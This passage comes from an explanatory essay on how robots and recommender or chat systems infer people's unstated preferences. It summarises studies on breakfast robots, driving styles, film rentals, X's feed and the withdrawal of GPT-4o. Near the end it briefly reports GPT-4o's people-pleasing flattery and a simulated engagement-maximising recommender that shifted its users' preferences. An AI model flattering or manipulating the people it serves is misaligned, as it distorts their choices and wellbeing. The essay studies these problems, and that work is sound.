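Stronger models released since then would probably make fewer errors. GPT-5.5 named 78% of the rules about order, compared with 70% for GPT-4.1, which Xu and colleagues tested earlier.

### Asking about breakfast

A robot cannot watch Ruth make every kind of breakfast before it makes one for her, so it will sometimes have to ask. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models ask about preferences in a simulated home described in text. The test has eight breakfast tasks, such as preparing an omelette, and 16 invented people with about 14 preferences each. One person might want non-dairy milk, iced tea, or cereal in the bowl before the milk. Five or six preferences apply to a typical task.

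A language model plays the person and answers the robot's questions. The score is the share of relevant preferences that the robot satisfies. If the robot doesn't make the tea, it fails every preference about tea. The table gives results for people who were not in the robot's training.

| Robot | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Asks when it chooses to, without training | 34.3% | 2.3 |
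| Asks when it chooses to, after training | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Knows every preference already | 65.5% | 0 |

All of these robots ran on Llama 3.1, an older model, so the differences between them are more informative than the percentages. Without training, the model made assumptions instead of asking. The robot that asked before every action satisfied more preferences, but it wasted some questions on things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

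To train the robot, Patel and colleagues used a teacher, which was a copy of the robot's model that had access to the person's preferences. Suppose the teacher would add almonds to the cereal and the robot would not. The robot then has to generate a question that might have led it to add them, such as whether the person wants any toppings. If the question raises the probability the robot assigns to the teacher's action, the question goes into the training data.

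A robot trained simply to copy the teacher's actions satisfied 16.5% of preferences, fewer than a robot that never asked anything. The teacher already knew about the almonds and had no reason to ask, so the robot learned to act without asking too.

Even the robot that knew every preference failed to satisfy about a third of them. It might fetch the butter and toast the bread but never butter the toast. Knowing the preference did not guarantee a good plan in the tests of rules about order either.

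Nearly ten questions is a lot for one breakfast, but the training did not penalise the robot for asking them. Patel and colleagues suggest adding a penalty and letting the robot remember what it learned from the same person before.

### Learning from the state of a room

A robot can learn some of what Ruth wants by looking at her home, without watching her or asking her anything. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. People easily forget to mention a preference that is already satisfied, but a robot can see the result.

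*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) includes an example in which Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest route. If Alice did not care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now while crossing the room. Since it is intact, the robot can infer that she walks round it. The robot can also infer goals to pursue. A basket of apples beside a tree suggests that Alice wants apples picked, because someone must have put them there.

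The method considers every history that could have led to the room as it is now. For each candidate reward function $\theta$, it asks how likely someone with those preferences would have been to leave the room in its present state $s_0$:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \,\to\, s_0} P(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Here $\tau$ is a possible history, and the sum runs over all histories that end in $s_0$. The method uses the noisy-rational model to calculate each history's probability, and looks for the reward function that makes the present state most likely.

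The same reasoning could protect Ruth's jigsaw. Suppose someone who didn't care about it would have cleared it away on any given day with probability 0.2, and someone who did care would have done so with probability 0.01. The robot starts by giving each possibility an even chance. After the jigsaw has been on the table for 14 days, its belief that Ruth cares should be

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99^{14}}{0.5 \times 0.99^{14} + 0.5 \times 0.80^{14}} \approx 0.95$$

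After only one day, it should be 0.55, because a jigsaw Ruth started yesterday is hardly any evidence, while one that has lasted two weeks in a busy room is good evidence.

Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a similar limit. If the vase stands in a corner that Alice rarely visits, it would probably have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learns little from finding it intact. Dust on the vase also reveals little, because it gathers without any effort from Alice.

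Telling the robot to change as little as possible would be a simpler way to protect the vase, but it would also discourage useful changes. A robot asked for coffee might go out and buy some to avoid using Alice's water and coffee maker.

It is harder to decide what the robot should do when the room and the instruction disagree. If Alice's room is messy, nothing in it suggests that she wants it clean, even if she has just asked the robot to tidy up. Shah and Krasheninnikov think the robot should ideally ask her. In their tests, it instead added the reward function inferred from the room to the one from the instruction, with a number to set how much the instruction counted. The tests also used small grid worlds in which the robot knew the result of every action, which no robot knows in a real house.

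A robot can also misread a room, because the room reflects what its owner has been able to do as well as what she wants. Ruth may keep her heaviest pan on the floor because she cannot lift it onto the shelf.

### Preferences fixed in advance

In each of these simulations, the preferences existed before the robot acted. Xu and colleagues drew each one from a list. Patel and colleagues wrote theirs down, along with small programs to check whether the robot had satisfied them. Shah and colleagues designed worlds simple enough for anyone to see the correct reward function.

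Researchers need a correct answer to score a robot, so the benchmarks, like the test of CIPHER, cover only unstated preferences. A person in ADAPT who prefers pour-over coffee will say so whenever the robot asks, but if Ruth had never drunk it, she could only guess whether she would prefer it.

Researchers could simulate someone who has to learn her own tastes, as Chan and colleagues did with their slot-machine players, but they would still have to decide what those tastes were and how she learned them. Researchers have to let people experience a robot to find out what those people have yet to discover about living with one.

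### Correcting a robot by hand

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) studied a robot arm that learns when someone pushes it. A typical arm gives way to a push and then returns to its planned path, as if the push had been an accident. Someone who wanted it to carry their coffee lower would have to keep pushing it down.

The robot that Losey and colleagues built treats the push as evidence about what the person wants. It estimates the path she is trying to produce, $\xi_h$, and compares this with its own planned path, $\xi_r$. It then adjusts its estimate of her reward function:

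$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\bigr)$$

Here $\Phi$ measures the features of a path, such as how close it stays to the table, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the robot reacts. The robot then plans a new path using the new estimate. If Ruth pushes the cup away from her laptop, the robot can learn to avoid the laptop altogether, instead of moving aside only where she pushed.

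One push usually changes several features at once. Suppose Ruth pushes the arm 0.4 units closer to the table, but also accidentally pulls it 0.1 units closer to herself. With $\alpha = 1$, the robot raises both weights by these amounts, as if she wanted hot coffee near her body. To avoid this, Losey and colleagues had the robot update only the weight of the feature that had changed most. A simulated person who tended to pull the arm towards their body had to correct the robot during 3.56 time steps on average with this rule, compared with 5.24 when the robot updated every weight.

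In one study, participants corrected a seven-jointed robot arm as it did three household tasks, each lasting 15 seconds. On all three tasks, they spent less time and effort correcting the robot that learned than one that returned to its original path.

But Losey and colleagues had no direct way to know what each participant wanted, so they chose the objective themselves, showed participants the ideal motion, and told them to produce it with as little pushing as possible. The study shows that people can convey a preference by pushing a robot, but not whether the robot would have learned the participants' own preferences.

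Some preferences cannot be conveyed by pushing the robot's arm. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of keeping a cup away from a laptop, where moving the arm does not change the distance between the two objects. The paper suggests letting people correct the scene instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects in a virtual room until the motion is acceptable. Because only the objects have moved, they must be the reason for the correction.

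Ngui and colleagues tested this with a laptop that the robot had to avoid and a cup beside it that didn't matter. When they corrected the robot by moving its arm, none of the learning methods could identify which object was important. When they moved the laptop away from the cup instead, one method learned something close to the right preference. The researchers made these corrections themselves, and they plan to study how other people would choose between moving the robot and moving the objects.

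### Making pizza with a robot

Ruth may be too busy with her own part of a job to keep correcting the robot. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, designed a method called PIE that also learns from a person's actions while the two work together. In the experiments, a robot arm passed ingredients to a person who assembled pizzas. The person might want to add the cheese before the sauce, or to have no more than two ingredients on the work surface at once. They could press one of two buttons to approve or disapprove of the robot's last action.

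PIE assumes that the same preferences govern what the person does and what they want from the robot:

$$R_H = R_H^{\text{goal}} + \gamma\, w^\top \phi_H \qquad\qquad R_R = R_R^{\text{goal}} + \gamma\, w^\top \phi_R$$

$R_H$ is the reward for the person's actions and $R_R$ the reward for the robot's. Each has one part for making the pizza and another for making it the preferred way. The features $\phi_H$ and $\phi_R$ differ because the person and the robot have different jobs, but the weights $w$ are the same. If Ruth could add either the cheese or the sauce and picks the cheese, the robot infers that she would also like it to pass the cheese first. The robot makes these inferences with the noisy-rational model and combines them with what it learns from the buttons.

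Candon and colleagues first simulated 100 people making ten pizzas each, at several levels of rationality. They then had 21 real people each make a practice pizza followed by three more. The error in the table is the distance between the robot's estimate of the weights and the correct weights, so zero means the estimate was exact.

| What the robot learned from | Error, simulated people | Error, real people | Wrong robot actions, real people |
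|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.005 | 46.6% |
| The person's own actions only | 0.24 | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.849 | 36.4% |

With simulated people, combining the two sources was clearly best. With real people, the overall difference between the methods could have been due to chance ($p = 0.07$), and the robot took slightly fewer wrong actions when it learned from the person's actions alone than when it combined the two sources. The buttons alone seem to have been a poor guide, which matters because most earlier robots learned only from deliberate feedback of this kind.

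The errors were much larger with real people than with simulated ones, partly because the real people made fewer pizzas. The simulated people also gave feedback at every step and always pressed the right button. Real people could choose whether to press a button, and a second robot on the table sometimes had to remind them.

Participants chose a preference from a list instead of coming up with their own, and an experimenter talked through imaginary situations with them to make sure they understood it. This gives people more say than assigning them an objective, but someone who had never thought about the order of cheese and sauce may have formed the preference by reading the list. After that, the robot only had to learn a preference the person already knew they had.

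PIE also relies on people wanting the robot to work the way they do. That assumption was safe for pizzas because Candon and colleagues defined the preferences to apply to both partners. It is less safe when someone hands over a job they used to do themselves.

### Being driven in your own style

Several teams had taught self-driving cars to imitate their owners. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people want a car that does this. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a large screen. They changed lanes, followed slower cars and turned at junctions.

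In a later session, the same people rode as passengers on parts of the route, with an aggressive style, a defensive style, another participant's style and a copy of their own. The researchers did not tell them that one of the styles was theirs, and disguised it by changing the scenery and the order of the manoeuvres and smoothing out wobbles in the steering. After each set of rides, participants rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving.

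To compare the styles, Basu and colleagues scored each one for defensiveness. They converted features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at junctions to a common scale, then averaged them.

Nine of the fifteen people preferred a style other than their own in at least one of the four driving situations. On average, people wanted the car to drive more defensively than they had driven themselves. But they tended to prefer whichever style they believed was theirs:

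| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| People who preferred the style they thought was most like their own | 80–93%, depending on the situation |
| People who failed to identify their own style | 46–67%, depending on the situation |
| Correlation between preferred style and the style they thought was theirs | 0.86 |
| Correlation between the style they thought was theirs and their actual style | 0.40 |

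One participant, riding in a copy of their own driving, remarked that the car had left more room than they would have done.

Suppose Ruth tells her car to drive the way she does. If it copies her actual driving, she may find it too aggressive. If it drives more cautiously, she may be satisfied and believe it has followed her instruction. Inverse reinforcement learning would not help if the car learned only from her driving, because the way she drives is different from the way she wants to be driven.

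People may have assumed that any style they liked must be their own, rather than choosing the style that matched how they already pictured their driving. The correlation of 0.86 fits both explanations, since people gave the two ratings in the same interview. No one asked them before the rides to describe how they wanted the car to drive, so the study does not directly measure how wrong their descriptions would have been.

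The preference for caution is also less general than the average suggests, since it was clear in only two of the four situations. In a third, which involved changing lanes behind a slowing car and then moving back, people on average chose a more aggressive style than their own. The main statistical test pooled about sixty choices from fifteen people, which makes the result look firmer than it is.

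The simulator did not move, so passengers could see braking and acceleration but not feel them. Sadigh pointed out that a real car makes people feel sick if it brakes too often. A style that seemed reassuring on the screen might therefore be unpleasant on the road. People also chose among only four styles, which may not have included the one they would have liked best.

Even so, this experiment could detect preferences that participants had not yet discovered, which the pizza study could not. Most of them had probably never been driven by a car that copied their driving, and they gave their ratings after experiencing it. The experiment cannot show whether the rides revealed a preference or created one. Basu and colleagues varied the order of the driving styles, but fifteen people are too few to tell whether starting with the aggressive car rather than the defensive one changed what riders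 wanted.

### How people want a robot arm to move

Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, found a similar gap between what people do and what they want from a machine. They had people demonstrate household tasks to a robot arm and then choose how it should perform them. They first tried a small set of options with ten people to check that the options were sensible. Another twenty then used a graphical interface to explore a wider range of motions for several tasks.

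The options came from a Pareto front, the set of motions for which no other available motion is better in one respect without being worse in another. The robot can drop a motion without asking Ruth if it is rougher than another and no better in any other way. Ruth then has to choose only where there is a trade-off, and her choices show how much each quality matters to her.

*Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, a news release from the journal's publisher, ELSP, describes the procedure. A participant might first show the robot how to put a dish in a dishwasher. Over several rounds, the robot estimated how the participant wanted it to move and repeated the task accordingly. The participant then demonstrated another task, such as closing the dishwasher, and the robot tried to reuse what it had learned.

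This worked less well than a designer would hope, because people wanted different motions for different tasks. The smoothness they wanted varied especially widely. Preferences also differed from person to person, although many people generally liked smooth motion. A robot could therefore start with a smooth motion for everyone, but it would have to adjust that motion for each person and task.

People also wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they did in their own demonstrations. Hertel and colleagues conclude that robots should not simply reproduce what people show them. The study found no overall preference for robots that move like humans, although many designers had assumed there would be one.

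It is less clear that people discovered this taste by watching the robot. Someone who guides a robot arm by hand may want it to move more smoothly than she can manage, and could have said so beforehand. Her demonstration would then have failed to convey a preference she already had but hadn't stated. The drivers are a stronger case, since many did not recognise their own style even when they experienced it.

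When the robot reused an earlier preference, it may also have influenced people's later ones. If it closes the dishwasher in the style Ruth chose for loading it, that style becomes her starting point, much as a first price did for the people who listened to noises. Preferences still differed between tasks, so the starting point cannot have fully determined them. Researchers could measure its effect with the two-group test described for bitter melon, starting one group with a smooth motion and the other with a rough one.

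An experimenter could compare inference directly with instruction by asking people to describe the motion they want before they see the robot, then letting them try several motions, including the one they described. If they kept their original choice, the instruction would have been enough.

The Lowell tasks were short and involved only a robot arm, and the drivers rode as passengers for a few minutes at a time. Ruth might find a slow, smooth arm reassuring on her first afternoon but frustrating after six months of waiting for it to close the dishwasher.

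## Evidence from recommenders, chatbots and home robots in use

Most of the experiments described so far took an hour or less, and the participants knew someone was studying them. Companies that rent out films, rank posts or run chatbots have records of what people do over months, in their own time and for their own reasons. These companies often act on those records and give little weight to what people say they want.

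### Films that people rent but put off watching

Suppose Ruth rents DVDs by post. She puts a documentary about the Second World War at the top of her list and an action film below it. Both arrive by Friday, and she watches the action film.

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for this pattern in the records of Quickflix, an Australian film rental company. They studied 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers between March and June 2006. Customers paid a flat monthly fee and could keep three films at a time for as long as they liked. Each customer kept a ranked list of films, and the company mailed the highest-ranked one available.

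The researchers had volunteers, 145 in all, rate 500 of the company's films on how much a person should watch each one for its lasting benefits and how much a person would want to watch it for immediate pleasure. Each film's score was the first rating minus the second. The researchers estimated scores for the company's other films from features such as genre. A 1942 documentary, *Kokoda Frontline*, scored highest.

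Customers kept high-scoring films longer. The model predicts that the same person would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers also reversed their own rankings, returning a pair of films in the opposite order 13.3% of the time when they had ranked the worthier film first and 11.3% of the time when they had ranked the less worthy one first.

Milkman and her colleagues attribute this delay to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate enjoyment. But someone might sensibly keep a documentary for the rare evening when she is in the mood for one. The researchers argue against this explanation because the delay shrank as people gained experience. They estimate that it was about 38% smaller for a customer with one standard deviation more rentals than average. They reason that if keeping documentaries had been a good strategy,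 experience should not have weakened it. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because customers might also have learned which documentaries they would enjoy.

The researchers also asked 121 people why they had returned films out of order. Of these, 64.5% said the more enjoyable film had appealed more when the time came, and 31.4% said they were saving the other one for the right mood. Respondents picked these explanations of their past choices from a list of three, so the answers warrant the same caution as the reasons Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for choosing stockings.

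The result fits the experiments in which people failed to predict how much money they would ask for a mug once they owned it. Ruth's list is a prediction of what she will want to watch on a later evening, and it is slightly too highbrow. But the effect among real customers is much smaller than most of the effects found in the laboratory. Customers returned 88% of the pairs of films in the order they had listed them, although in some cases the second film must have arrived too late for them to return it first. The estimated scores were also rough, which probably hid part of the effect.

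A rental company would send Ruth documentaries if it relied on her list, and action films if it relied on how quickly she returned each film. Neither record shows which kind she was happier to have watched.

### Why a long visit may be a bad sign

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest has eaten nearly all of them, so the host refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

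Kleinberg and his colleagues model a person as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. Suppose Ruth is watching short videos. Each is worth $\bar v$ on average to her reflective side, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ if she spent it on something else. After each video there is a probability $q$ that she would still get something out of another. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her. After any video there is also a probability $p$ that her impulsive side moves her to the next one before she can think about leaving. The researchers call $p$ the moreishness of the content.

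If she visits at all, the expected number of videos she watches is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the expected value of the visit to her reflective side is

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the time until she has had enough, and the second covers the time she spends unable to stop. The second term makes the visit longer but less valuable. For example, let $W$ be 1 and $\bar v$ be 2.

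| Videos on offer | $q$ | $p$ | Videos watched | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original selection | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A selection that stays interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| A more moreish selection | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| A still more moreish selection | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A company that counts only videos watched cannot tell the second row from the third, even if it wants to make Ruth happy. In the last row, a visit would leave her worse off on average, so she stays away. If the company had raised $p$ gradually, it would have seen her visits grow to ten videos and then stop without warning.

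The model gives the company no motive to exploit her, so the error comes entirely from treating her behaviour as her preference. The model also assumes that her reflective side's preferences are the real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions of this kind are unavoidable, and most people who have eaten more crisps than they meant to would probably accept this one.

A second assumption, that Ruth knows roughly how good a visit will be before she decides to make it, looks less safe. People in the mug experiments mispredicted how they would react only minutes later. If Ruth kept expecting to watch five videos and then leave, she might go on visiting in the last row too, and the company would never get the warning.

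### Comparing Twitter's feed with what users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users of Twitter, since renamed X. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the person was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

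The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers varied.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| The reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
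| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more than the latest tweets. But engagement was a bad guide for political tweets, where the algorithm picked much angrier ones that people wanted less. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, as Kleinberg and his colleagues would expect from moreish content.

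Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person had said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that followed people's wishes might be more pleasant but more one-sided. But the researchers had few tweets to re-rank, and the algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that people would have been glad to read.

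The study's "stated preferences" also differ from instructions given in advance, because people judged each tweet just after reading it, as the students in Viappiani's study judged flats they could see on the screen. The results support asking people about particular things they have just seen much more strongly than asking them beforehand to describe the feed they would like.

Some kinds of behaviour seem to be better evidence of what people want than others. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values (average correlation 0.30), but the algorithm tended to promote posts expressing values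 they cared less about (correlation −0.15).

People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies hardly matched at all. For Democrats, the correlation for replies was slightly negative. Many people probably reply to disagree. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so arguing with a post may bring a person more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this mechanism directly, and they recorded only about 65 replies among 961 reactions (6.8%).

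A home robot could make the same mistake. If Ruth shouts at her robot whenever it plays the news, and the robot counts shouting as interest, it will play more news.

In the studies of ideal partners, people's reactions corrected what they had said about themselves. A designer who learns from this to trust behaviour over words will misjudge what people want from political tweets, because there people's statements corrected what their clicks implied.

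### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made its new language model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Many distraught users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and one told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

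Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% said people depended on it for work. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to the end of March 2026. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each post could count towards two categories of reason.

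| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Its conversational style or the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of work | 11.4% |

Some people who used GPT-4o simply because it was the default may have discovered how much they liked it only when they lost it. Someone who has talked to only one chatbot may not notice that it is warm until she uses a less warm one, just as Hsee's voters could not judge 1,000 jobs until they saw 5,000. One user wrote that having to use a new model was like meeting a new person.

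But other users had plainly known for a long time. They had given the model names such as Rui and Hugh, and relied on it when anxious or depressed. Their preference was unstated because they had no reason to mention it to OpenAI while nobody was threatening to take the model away.

Users probably did not have this attachment before they started using the model. Among the posts that mentioned personalised help or a shared history, 63% also mentioned trust or a relationship. This suggests that much of the attachment formed over months of conversation. If so, no questionnaire could have found it when OpenAI launched the model in May 2024.

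The protest had causes besides attachment. In Lai's sample, posts complaining of a lost choice were almost twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to mention friendship or grief. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", about half mentioned rights. Some people with no strong preference between the models may therefore have objected to OpenAI choosing for them. Others thought GPT-5 performed worse. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, reproduces a complaint that the new version contradicted itself.

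The endowment effect is another possible explanation. Losing GPT-4o might have hurt even people who would have been just as happy with GPT-5 if they had started with it.

Users may also have been wrong about what had changed. Many called the newer models cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this description across generations of GPT models and concluded that their empathy had not changed. If that is right, users resembled the shoppers who praised the weave of identical stockings. However, "warmth" in a user's post may mean something different from empathy in a clinical assessment.

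Flattery may have been part of GPT-4o's appeal. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as people-pleasing, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it too agreeable. A person can enjoy flattery and still wish, on reflection, for less of it, so this preference would raise the same problem as the crisps.

The posts cannot show how common each reaction was, because nobody had asked these users to rate the model before August and the hashtag attracted people who wanted it back. OpenAI could have learned more by letting people talk to both models without knowing which was which. Users who still picked GPT-4o would have preferred how it behaved, apart from any attachment to its name or anger about its removal.

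### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's style and warmth. It changed the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and gave users settings for warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026, it announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

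The settings were a sensible response to an unstated preference about style. Once a warmth control exists, people know they can ask for warmth. But protest posts peaked around the final retirement, so the settings had not satisfied everyone. One user had written that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui", and a warmth control cannot bring back a particular companion.

The 0.1% figure may also understate how many people wanted to use GPT-4o. The model was no longer the default, and OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. Since September, ChatGPT had been able to switch models during a sensitive conversation, whichever one the user had selected, so people who valued GPT-4o for emotional support had less reason to select it. The number of posts Wu collected may overstate the demand, because 6,270 accounts wrote them all, an average of about ten each.

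### Asking 80,000 people what they want

OpenAI might have avoided some of this by asking its users first, but a general survey would probably not have helped. The AI company Anthropic describes one such survey in *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Its chatbot, Claude, interviewed existing Claude users, asking everyone the same set of questions and adapting the follow-ups to their answers. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part in one week. One question was what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand.

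According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for software developers, the most common answer was professional excellence (19%), followed by life management and personal transformation (14% each). A company can learn from these answers which problems people would like help with, but almost nothing about how they want that help given. GPT-4o and GPT-5 could both help someone excel at work, and a person who answered "professional excellence" might still have been miserable to lose one of them.

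Only 1% of people failed to describe a vision, though some of the others may have formed theirs during the interview. An adaptive interviewer can bring out unstated preferences, as GPT-4 did with its questions about email addresses, but it cannot show a person how she would feel after a year with a household robot.

The survey found that people valued emotional support from AI and also worried about becoming dependent on it. A record of clicks would miss that worry, because someone who talks to a chatbot every night produces the same record whether or not she has it. A company that wants to know about the worry has to ask its users.

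### Feeding robots in people's homes

There is much less evidence about robots that people have lived with. Some of the most relevant comes from robots that feed people who cannot feed themselves. A meal involves many preferences that are hard to specify in advance, such as how quickly the next mouthful should come and whether the robot should wait while someone is talking.

*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a robot that scoops up food, wipes the spoon and brings it to a person's mouth. After about 2,000 feeding runs with nine able-bodied people, the researchers took the robot to the California home of Henry Evans, who is paralysed. Over three days, it completed 70 runs without a fault.

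That number shows that the robot could do the job in a real house but, like the length of a website visit, not how much the person enjoyed the result. Evans would have needed to eat whether or not he liked the robot's pace or the angle of the spoon.

The design avoided some guesswork because the user started each stage from a web page. A person who decides when each mouthful comes does not have to describe the right pace beforehand, and the robot does not have to infer it. But she has to keep giving commands throughout the meal, which may be tiring or get in the way of conversation.

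A newer system called FEAST lets people invent their own gestures for controlling the robot, which leaves room for preferences its designers did not foresee. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), the designers first studied the needs of 21 people with disabilities, then tried the system for five days in homes with two community researchers, who take part in a project on behalf of the people it is meant to serve. Another team has used a feeding robot in homes, offices and cafeterias. The setting matters because someone may be happy with a robot's movements when she eats alone but embarrassed by them in front of colleagues.

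Researchers have not yet worked out how to combine this kind of personal adjustment with shared meals. Trials of three or five days are also too short to show how preferences develop, because after five days a person is still getting used to having a robot at the table. The Quickflix customers changed their habits over months, and people had talked to GPT-4o for more than a year before they protested at losing it.

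## Objections to replacing instructions with inference

A robot that lives with Ruth for years has time to change her tastes as well as learn them. It decides which dishes she tries and which films she hears about, then infers her tastes from how she reacts. If its choices also shape those tastes, it may only be confirming preferences it produced.

Russell accepts that no useful robot can entirely avoid influencing people's preferences. He has little objection to a preference update, but a preference change troubles him for two reasons. First, it is unclear whether a decision should follow the preferences a person has when she makes it or the ones she will have afterwards. Doctors face this problem when seriously ill patients change their wishes about end-of-life care, often dramatically. Second, someone who prefers A to B seems to have no reason to undergo an experience that will make her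 prefer B, because she would then choose something she does not now want.

Russell's tentative solution is for machines to learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about the process by which their preferences change, not about the result. Someone who says she wants to stop wanting cake already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference. But she might also think that travelling, or spending time alone to think, would give her better preferences, without knowing what they would be. Russell calls a process preference-neutral if the person does not expect it to push her preferences in any particular direction. He points out that some such processes, such as hitting oneself on the head, are undesirable because few people expect them to improve their preferences.

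In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish between the preferences a person wants to have and how she wants to acquire them. Ruth might be glad to like vegetables more, but object if the robot achieved this by hiding all other food.

### Whether feeds make people more predictable

Russell's main example of harmful preference change is social media. He claims that an algorithm that maximises clicks does better by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict than by just showing them what they already like to click on. In his view, people with extreme political opinions are more predictable, so the algorithm learns to make its users more extreme.

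In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which Russell co-wrote, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used a simulation to show how a recommender could manipulate its users' preferences. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove the simulated users' preferences towards the same point. It scored 7.49 for engagement, while one that planned only one step ahead scored 5.71. When the researchers judged the same recommendations by the users' initial preferences, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the other scored 1.99. However, they had built the simulation so that users with certain preferences chose less randomly and were therefore easier to engage. They acknowledged that nobody had measured how much real recommenders manipulate preferences in this way.

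Extreme content also has a simpler explanation. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* points out that such content gets clicks immediately, so training might favour it even if it made nobody more predictable.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among users who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made their views on policies and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations overall. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on users who started with it on. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after switching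 it off.

What people see first may therefore have a lasting effect. But the two groups had chosen their original feeds, and those who had opted out of the default might have reacted differently anyway. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people supported or on hostility between the parties. The study is good evidence that a feed can shift opinions, but it did not test whether users became more predictable.

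*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube. Recommendations designed to trap people in a filter bubble had little effect on their attitudes. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so years of use might have a larger effect.

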